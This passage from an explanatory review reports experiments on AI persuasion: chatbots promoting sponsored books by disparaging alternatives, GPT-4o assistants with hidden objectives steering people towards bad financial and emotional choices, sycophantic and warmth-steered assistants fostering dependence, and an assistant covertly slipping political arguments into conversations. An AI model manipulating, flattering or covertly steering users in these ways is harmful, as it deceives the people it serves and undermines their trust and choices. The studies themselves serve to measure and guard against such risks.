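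Salvi and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. People were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model directed its warnings only at unsponsored books rather than equally at all books. The corresponding figures were 19 points for describing unsponsored books flatly and 12 points for personal references. The models chose these tactics during the conversation, so the figures are associations and may partly reflect which people were easy to persuade.

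If the pattern is causal, memory could help an assistant with some sales tactics more than others. Stored notes would give it more personal details to connect with a product. But the two tactics most closely tied to success involve disparaging the alternatives, which an assistant can do without knowing anything about the customer.

### What the sponsorship label changed

In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted product. Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

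Labels may still be useful, because the margin of error was about 7 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a fall of more than 12 points. The researchers also tested the labels two weeks after the unlabelled version, with newly recruited participants, so people were not randomly assigned to see a label. But even with the largest fall within that margin, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book, far more than 20%.

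The label did help people recognise the promotion, roughly doubling detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Some participants might have seen a label but not thought of open sponsorship as bias, so the 35.1% figure probably understates how many people noticed the labels.

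The chatbot's sales methods hardly changed. It still praised the sponsored books and cast doubt on the others, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A reader who sees a label on one book can't tell from it that the chatbot has made the rival books sound unfairly dull. To correct for that, she would have to distrust everything the chatbot wrote, even the parts that seemed unrelated to the advertisement.

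This result fits Klenk's view that manipulation can happen in the open. It also counts against the prediction that disclosing who profits from an answer would remove most of its influence. A stronger disclosure might still work, such as requiring the chatbot to say that it was instructed to talk down the other books. Salvi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using one model to recommend products and a separate one to sell advertising.

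When the researchers told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting sponsored books, it used fewer personal references and described the unsponsored books more fully. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still about twice what chance would produce, and detection accuracy fell to 9.5%. Just 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded without a label or an instruction to hide. A company worried about its reputation might accept lower sales to make its promotion harder to notice.

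### What people did after learning the truth

Before debriefing participants, Salvi and colleagues offered each one $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, since people who had merely given in should have been more likely to take the money.

The offer also shows that most participants cared little about their book. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar. People who barely mind which book they get are easy to steer, and they may resist much more when choosing where to put their savings. Steered participants kept their book at a similar rate to the others, which shows that they were not noticeably less satisfied, but satisfaction with a book they had not yet read is a limited test.

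The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them, on net, gave it up. The fall was no smaller among people who had seen the warning and labels. They already knew about the sponsorship, so they must have learned something more from the debriefing, perhaps how actively the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

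Most people who had kept their book continued to do so. They may have endorsed the choice on reflection or wanted to appear consistent, or the book may have been good, since the researchers had built the catalogue from lists of readers' favourite books. To tell whether steering did any harm, the researchers would have needed to find out later whether people read and enjoyed what they chose.

### Assistants with a hidden objective

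In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed one good option and three bad ones for each decision, whereas a sponsored book in the book experiment could be as good as any other. The 233 participants did not spend their own money. Each played a person with a stated problem and budget, and rated the four options from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

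Some participants made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a clothes shop. The bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees. Others decided how to cope with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work. Their good option was to deal with the problem actively, and their bad options were to avoid it, vent without solving anything, or blame themselves.

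The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and had instructions to act in the user's interest. The second was manipulative and had a secret target, under which it got 100 points for moving the user to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. The third had the same target and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

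In the financial decisions, the manipulative assistant moved people to a bad option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, without explaining why. The gap is large either way, at 33 or 27 points. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The neutral assistant moved people to the good financial option more often, in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative one.

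Adding the list of techniques made almost no difference to how often people moved to a bad option (59.6% for money and 41.5% for emotional problems). Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but even the assistant without the list was instructed to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. The result therefore shows only that GPT-4o didn't need the list to pursue a hidden objective. With about 39 people for each combination of assistant and type of decision, the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in bad choices from the techniques.

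Participants seldom objected, and more than 86% of those whose assistant had only a hidden target called it helpful. Without being asked, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the financial decisions and 8% did in the emotional ones. When the assistant also had the list of techniques, the share rose to 29% in the financial decisions. The book experiment found a similar trade-off between persuading hard and staying unnoticed.

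All three assistants, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's personality made manipulation easier. People with lower self-esteem tended to make worse financial decisions, but the researchers tested many traits, so this link could be due to chance.

The decisions were imaginary, which protected participants but weakens the findings, because people may follow bad advice more readily when nothing is at stake. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Testing whether an assistant can talk a distressed person into blaming herself would be unethical, so experiments provide the least evidence about the people most at risk of harm from manipulation.

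### How developers use such tests

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model, without extra safeguards, could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it. This wording comes from version 3.1 (April 2026), the newest version that Google DeepMind lists.

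Google tests each new frontier model before its first public release. It sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level, to leave time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. Before releasing a model that reaches the critical level, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring and action against abusive accounts, and justify the remaining risk in writing.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 participants recruited through the website Prolific. Gemini 3 Pro changed their beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures. It was not clearly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative cues more often. Google concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, but the report's section on manipulation does not state what result would have reached it.

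A study of a few hundred people could also miss a difference of several percentage points between two models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a newer generation, so the result for Gemini 3 Pro no longer describes the company's strongest model.

The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", a term that suggests criminals or propagandists. The term fits poorly with a shop that steers millions of customers towards slightly worse purchases, or a company that does the same to users of its own assistant. Each loss might be small and the conduct legal. In the book experiment, ordinary public models were highly persuasive once they were given a sales goal, and Google had judged one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, well short of the critical level. A model can therefore pass Google's test and still be effective at selling for whoever writes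 its instructions.

Other developers treat the risk differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, but version 2 (April 2025) dropped the category and left persuasion to OpenAI's usage policies and its guidelines for model behaviour.

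One argument for OpenAI's choice is that the same models behaved neutrally or sold aggressively depending on their instructions, so rules about instructions may matter more than a limit on capability. But under version 2, no persuasion test result would by itself oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay a release.

### The EU code and the missing user history

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide for developers. METR's (2025) sample framework for following it lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks to assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure attempts to manipulate, because a company can observe a model's behaviour before release but cannot ethically cause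 serious harm in order to measure it.

The code does not require every developer to run the same manipulation test. METR's sample framework leaves developers to select or build suitable evaluations and provides for outside assessors. A company could test a model with a user's real history, but it could also follow Google's published method, in which the chatbot has no information about the user beyond what they say in the conversation. King's list of planned research includes deeply held beliefs, audio, video and models that act on a user's behalf, but not long-term memory.

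Google's framework states that evaluations should try to cover the systems people are likely to build with a model, including additions that make it more capable. Memory is one such addition, and Gemini users already have it. The wording of the manipulation threshold would also allow evaluations with memory, since it refers to changes "over the course of interactions" and does not limit these to one conversation.

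Testing with real histories would be awkward because participants would have to agree to give private conversations to a persuading chatbot without learning exactly how it would use them. But Jain and colleagues have already collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from students and given them to models, and the book experiment shows that a useful test of steering can involve very low stakes. A study could combine these approaches by recording people's everyday use of an assistant, then letting them shop with a persuading chatbot that had either their history or an empty memory. If the history raised the share of sponsored choices, the increase would show how much it helped the seller.

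## Trials lasting days or weeks on closeness, reliance and disclosure

The persuasion and steering experiments were too short for anyone to get to know the chatbot. In four longer trials, people talked to the same assistant repeatedly for between five days and four weeks. Two of these trials randomly varied whether the assistant could draw on earlier conversations, which directly tests the premise that a shared history builds trust and attachment. In both, people's feelings about the assistant changed over time, but memory had little effect on the change.

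### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who each had five daily conversations with an AI assistant about their relationships with other people. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as boundaries with someone who drained the participant's energy, or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. The assistant had no hidden goal, unlike in the Google DeepMind manipulation tests, which Akbulut also led.

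The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants. The control assistant started afresh every day. The memory assistant received a summary of all earlier conversations, which a model rewrote after each session with instructions to keep details such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue". The survey assistant received a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events. The questionnaire typically took 26 minutes to fill in, so this assistant had a lot of information on the first day, but it received no new information afterwards. The researchers instructed the memory and survey assistants to use relevant details in their answers without announcing what they knew. Participants rated both assistants 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than the control on a seven-point scale of how personal the answers felt.

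Before collecting data, the researchers *preregistered* their main questions by publishing what they would test and how. This stops a team from picking out whichever results look striking. They also applied a stricter standard to these results to allow for the number of tests. Their other results are exploratory and have no such correction. About one in twenty unrelated tests can be expected to pass the usual cutoff by chance, so the exploratory results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

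| Outcome | Memory compared with no memory | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | No clear difference (4.18 and 4.16 out of 7) | Preregistered |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| How intimate people said the conversations were | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | No clear difference | Preregistered |
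| Regret about sharing information | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.48 more, out of 10 | Exploratory |
| Daily growth in personal disclosures | 0.25, compared with 0.16 | Exploratory |
| Willingness to act on the first day's advice | 0.34 points lower, out of 7 | Exploratory |

Participants rated their closeness to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures in which two circles, representing themselves and the AI, overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, at a similar rate in all three groups. The margin of error for the difference between memory and no memory was about 0.25 points either way, so memory might have had a small effect on closeness over five days, but a large one is unlikely. Closeness rose no faster with the survey assistant, which had a profile covering much of the person's life.

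### Half a suggestion and a few more confidences

The test of reliance was a task unrelated to relationships. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 workable uses for a paperclip. They were told that each valid use would earn them 10 cents and that a fully valid list would earn an extra $2. They could open a box with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal.

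Memory had no clear effect on the preregistered measure of over-reliance, which was the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. But people who had used the memory assistant accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. If memory had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100.

Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the assistant's notes can't have made them more appealing to a particular person. If the difference is real, five days with an assistant that remembered them made people slightly more willing to accept AI suggestions on an unrelated task. The argument about memory depends on trust carrying over in this way, for example from recipes to savings accounts. However, accepting a plausible suggestion was sensible, because participants expected to be paid for it. The impossible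 suggestions are a better test of misplaced trust, but an imperfect one, because the researchers' list of impossible uses included replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do.

The result on disclosure is also exploratory, and it matters more for consent. A model counted the separate feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that people mentioned. The count grew about 60% faster with the memory assistant than with the control, mainly because people shared more opinions and personal experiences. But the average over the five days was 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant after correction.

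Yet people with the memory assistant did not describe their conversations as more intimate. One possible reason is that when an assistant asks about yesterday's quarrel, answering may not feel like confiding. If so, someone like Anna could add to her file without noticing that she was telling the assistant more. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure how sensitive the extra disclosures were, so the disclosures may have been trivial.

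The findings on advice are harder to explain. After the first conversation, people with the memory assistant were less willing than the control group to act on their assistant's advice, although the memory assistant had nothing to remember yet. The likely cause is the instruction to personalise, which the control assistant did not receive. In the tests on models alone, an instruction to use personal information also sometimes seemed to matter more than the information itself. Willingness to follow advice rose in every group over the five days, but there was no clear sign that the memory group caught up.

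Participants also said how comfortable they would be asking other people for personal advice. Comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. By the end, the survey group was clearly more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. Every participant used an AI, so the trial can't show how much of the fall the conversations caused.

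The researchers planned for 380 people in each group, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. They ended up with about 330, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

### Turning an assistant's warmth up and down

Kirk's essay on socioaffective alignment, described earlier, suggested that memory makes a chatbot harder to replace. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later varied both memory and warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 3,534 British adults for two studies. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and, about a month later, answered more questions.

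The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, or to debate British policy. They also randomly gave about half of the assistants memory, which summarized facts about the person, the person's preferences and emotions, and the assistant's past advice. Only the four-week study could test memory, because an assistant has nothing to remember in a single conversation.

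The assistant also had one of five levels of what Kirk and colleagues call *relationship-seeking*. At higher levels it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship, while at lower levels it was formal and impersonal.

To set the level, the researchers used a *steering vector*. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. From about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one, the researchers trained a list of numbers *v* that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations at one particular layer. Subtracting it makes cold replies more likely. The new activations are

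*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *h* is the model's normal activations and *λ* sets the strength and direction of the change. The five levels were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

The researchers used a steering vector to make the model warm or cold, rather than written instructions, because a participant might have asked an instructed model to change its manner. When simulated users did so, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model hardly moved. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effects attributed to warmth in this trial may be effects of flattery.

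### Liking less and wanting more

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern. To measure liking, they asked participants to rate how engaging and likeable the assistant was after each conversation, from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they asked participants each Friday to rate how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

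In the first conversation, people found the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to enjoy the cold ones more. But their sadness at stopping rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster at warmer settings. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, and they never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

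Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant for good. Sadness about an ending is normal and isn't necessarily a sign of dependence. But sadness over the whole month was also 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and people who had used the warm versions were more interested in AI companionship afterwards.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.3, and that models had been getting warmer each year. A developer who kept adjusting warmth to maximise engagement might therefore settle near the level that also produced the most attachment.

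Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the assistant, which took extra time for no extra pay. Among people who had used the assistant for four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those among people who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this difference is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study.

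### One extra case in 23

To look for dependence in individuals, Kirk and colleagues fitted one line to each person's liking for the assistant over the four weeks and another to how much they wanted it. Both lines rose for 45% of people, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the assistant more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers call a sign of "dependency formation".

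This pattern was more common with the warm assistants. The researchers express the difference as a *number needed to harm*, a measure borrowed from medicine:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with warm versions − share affected with cold versions)

For every 23 people who used a warm assistant instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When the researchers compared personal conversations with a warm assistant to political debates with a cold one, the number was 11, or about 9 percentage points.

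The pattern resembles dependence, since the desire for the assistant grows while enjoyment falls, but the data do not establish harm. The classification depends on whether each line slopes up or down, so the group could include a person whose feelings barely changed. The line for wanting is also based on four weekly answers to one question, the last given just before the assistant disappeared. Warm assistants had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's emotional or social health. The figure of one in 23 is best read as an estimate of how often warmth produced an early warning sign in ordinary adults, not of how often it made someone dependent.

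The researchers used this classification to make three comparisons, on warmth, personal topics and the combination of the two. None involved memory, so the figure does not show how much an assistant's memory adds to the risk.

### What memory changed over four weeks

Participants could easily tell whether their assistant had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, those whose assistant had memory gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. But memory did not make the assistant more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

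Memory did change how people thought about the assistant. On a scale from "more like a tool" (0) to "more like a friend" (100), it moved ratings about 3 points towards "friend", with a margin of error from 0.5 to 5.5. It also made AI assistants in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on the same two measures, at 14 and 11 points. Kirk and colleagues write that memory improved "some markers of relational health" but describe its effects as mostly null.

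A 3-point shift towards friendship is small, and most people still thought of the assistant as a tool. But the shift matters for the argument about trust, because Schneier worried that people would mistake a service for a friend. The trial supports a weaker claim, that an assistant seems a little more like a friend to people when it remembers them, even though they do not enjoy its company more.

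### Heavy use and emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. Because so many did not finish, the groups may no longer have been as similar as random assignment had made them.

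Participants in the trial who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people dependent, but the researchers did not assign the extra use. Heavy use may have made people dependent, growing dependence may have led them to use ChatGPT more, or something else in their lives that month may have caused both.

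The relationship between daily use and dependence was also weak: people who differed by one standard deviation in daily use differed by about 0.1 points on the five-point dependence scale at the end of the month. The average score after the first week was 1.45, close to the minimum. The scale's items cover distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, so it measures attachment as well as dependence.

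Averages can hide a small group with larger problems. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), divided participants into tenths by total use and found clear increases in dependence and clear falls in socialising among the heaviest users. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial is unlikely to reflect the habits of people who talk to a companion app all evening.

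After adjusting for time spent with the assistant, Fang and colleagues found less dependence with either voice than with text, and less with personal topics than with a free choice of topic. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. People may therefore come to need an assistant through asking it for practical help and advice as well as through confiding in it. However, the assigned version affected how long people talked. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Adjusting for time spent may therefore have distorted these comparisons, even though the versions were randomly assigned.

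Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations made people rely on the assistant more, which seems to contradict this result. But they compared personal conversations with policy debates, whereas Fang and colleagues compared them with conversations in which people could discuss anything, including their feelings.

The trial offers no evidence on memory because, according to the companion report, the researchers left ChatGPT's memory on in both the text and voice versions. There was also no group without a chatbot. Participants were on average slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable at the end than at the start, but the time of year could account for both changes.

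### Advice and flattery without memory

Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers or relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. Going by the study's title, following the advice did not improve their well-being.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested what happens when people seek such advice repeatedly. Their main trial divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no AI conversations. The conversations were about situations in which the person might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers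 reset the chat history each time, so no version remembered earlier conversations.

People nonetheless felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, more so with the agreeable version than with the neutral one. Those with the agreeable version also became more inclined to ask it for personal advice, relative to asking friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people.

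Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the fall in satisfaction is less certain than a result they set out to test. If the fall is real, it may be because friends seem less understanding to someone who has grown used to constant agreement. The difference in satisfaction was associated with how closely the AI matched other people in making participants feel understood. The researchers detected no loss of social contact, so counting the hours people spend with friends would miss the fall in satisfaction.

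In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Letting users choose an assistant's manner may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

It's not clear why people felt more understood over time in this trial but less understood in the one by Kirk and colleagues. The models and questions differed, and half of the British participants were debating policy, which gives an assistant less opportunity to show that it understands someone. But in both trials, the feeling changed over time whether or not the assistant could remember the participants. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to strengthen the effects they found, but they did not test this.

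### Why memory may have made so little difference

The two memory trials are evidence against the idea that people quickly become attached to an assistant because it remembers them. They are weaker evidence about how memory affects people over a year of ordinary use.

One reason is that the assistants had little to remember. By the last day of the five-day trial, the memory assistant had notes on four conversations, which totaled at most 80 minutes. By the end of the four-week trial, the total was about three hours at most. By contrast, someone who has used ChatGPT since its running summary appeared in 2025 may have told it about a job, an illness and a divorce.

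The assigned topics also limited how useful the notes could be. In ordinary use, memory helps most when the same facts matter repeatedly, such as a user's gluten allergy or the camera they buy parts for. The five-day trial changed the topic every day, and participants in the other trial, who debated policy, had even less reason to care whether the assistant remembered them. If memory builds trust by saving people work, neither trial gave it much chance to do so.

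Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a warm manner creates an illusion of memory. Among people whose assistant remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated its answers as more personalised by 13 points out of 100. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues fits this idea, since an assistant without memory made people feel increasingly understood. But the illusion can explain only part of the null result, because real memory raised ratings of how much the assistant seemed to remember by 50 points, and people still liked it no better.

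Both trials also set the number of conversations and paid people to have them, so they could not show whether memory brings people back more often or keeps them from switching to a rival that would have to learn about them from scratch. Bogen's argument about dependence rests mainly on how hard it is to switch. To test it, researchers could let people use an assistant as much as they liked for several months, then offer them a better one with an empty memory and see who switches.

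Both assistants also lacked the kind of record that worries critics most. Akbulut and colleagues told theirs to use what people had said about themselves and not to speculate further. The insurance-selling system kept a log of which approaches had worked on someone, but the researchers in these two trials didn't have their assistants do so.

An assistant could also influence people who don't feel close to it, for example by using what it remembers about them to choose a better argument. A questionnaire about friendship would not detect this. In each week of the four-week trial, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the assistant, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because participants were randomly assigned an assistant with or without memory, their answers could show whether several weeks of shared history make an assistant more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues left those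 results for a separate paper.

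## A field experiment on covert persuasion by a familiar assistant

A company that controls a popular assistant could instruct it to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters who had already used the same assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the assistants quietly argued against their user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 from one openly persuasive conversation.

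### Setting up the assistant

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice, file uploads and a choice between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. The researchers asked people who already used an AI to bring a "handoff document", written by that AI, with their preferences and instructions. This document was added to the new assistant's other instructions, so it had information about the user from the start.

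During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. In the covert group (1,422 people), they gave the assistant an extra, hidden instruction. The control group (1,106) kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

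The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. The model could then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation, and only if they fitted naturally. A second model checked for additions that seemed forced, and the system deleted some of these before the participant saw them. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to mention in a conversation about work or money.

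| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on the five-point answer scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in an imagined vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
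| Rise in the feeling that it was biased | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant. It passed the researchers' preregistered test, which counted only movement towards the side the assistant argued. A test for movement in either direction would land almost exactly on the usual cutoff. The top of the margin of error, 0.069 standard deviations, is more informative because it makes a large average effect very unlikely. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was building up. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasts.

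### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published a week before the experiment, Tadepalli (2026) asked why the persuasive power that AI shows in studies has left so little trace elsewhere. The political scientist John Zaller's model of persuasion offers one answer. A person has to *receive* a message before she can *accept* it, and most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. The average effect on a population therefore depends on two things:

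average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* how hard it can be for a political campaign to get people to talk with a chatbot in the first place. They spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages.

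An assistant with existing users doesn't have to recruit them, but it has to wait for a suitable subject to come up. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. A company could make the same changes to its own product.

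Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments for the assigned side. Overall, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers' figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.136. If 100 people shift by an average of 0.034, their total shift is 3.4. If 49 of them never encountered an argument and so didn't move, the whole 3.4 must have come from the other 51, so their average shift is 3.4 divided by 51. This assumes that the hidden instruction affected people only through such arguments.

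The tenfold gap between the two methods arose partly because covert persuasion reached only 51% of the group, which accounts for a factor of about two, and partly because it had a weaker effect on the people it reached, which accounts for a factor of about five. If those people had moved as much as those who had the open conversation, the average across the covert group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times what the researchers found.

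### Why the covert arguments were weak

The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Basic income was also the subject of the open chat, so participants could raise objections and get replies. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets gives readers little reason to reconsider their views.

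More remarks didn't make the assistant more persuasive, at least within the range the experiment covered. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, but their opinions moved no further than those of the third with the fewest, who averaged 0.78. Both averages are low for eight weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to hearing the same argument every day.

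Timing may explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opportunity for a covert remark in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly. Their estimate was also still well below the 0.36 for the open conversation.

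The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

A pilot study on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle either. Before the main experiment, the researchers secretly instructed some assistants to argue that social media is good for mental health and others to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with their assistants. In the first survey afterwards, those with the one-sided assistant had become more favourable to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and too small to distinguish from zero by the end of the main experiment. The pilot's instruction also allowed longer arguments and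 told the model to look for sources that supported its side. A hidden aim can evidently influence users when they are already discussing the subject.

### What the experiment leaves out

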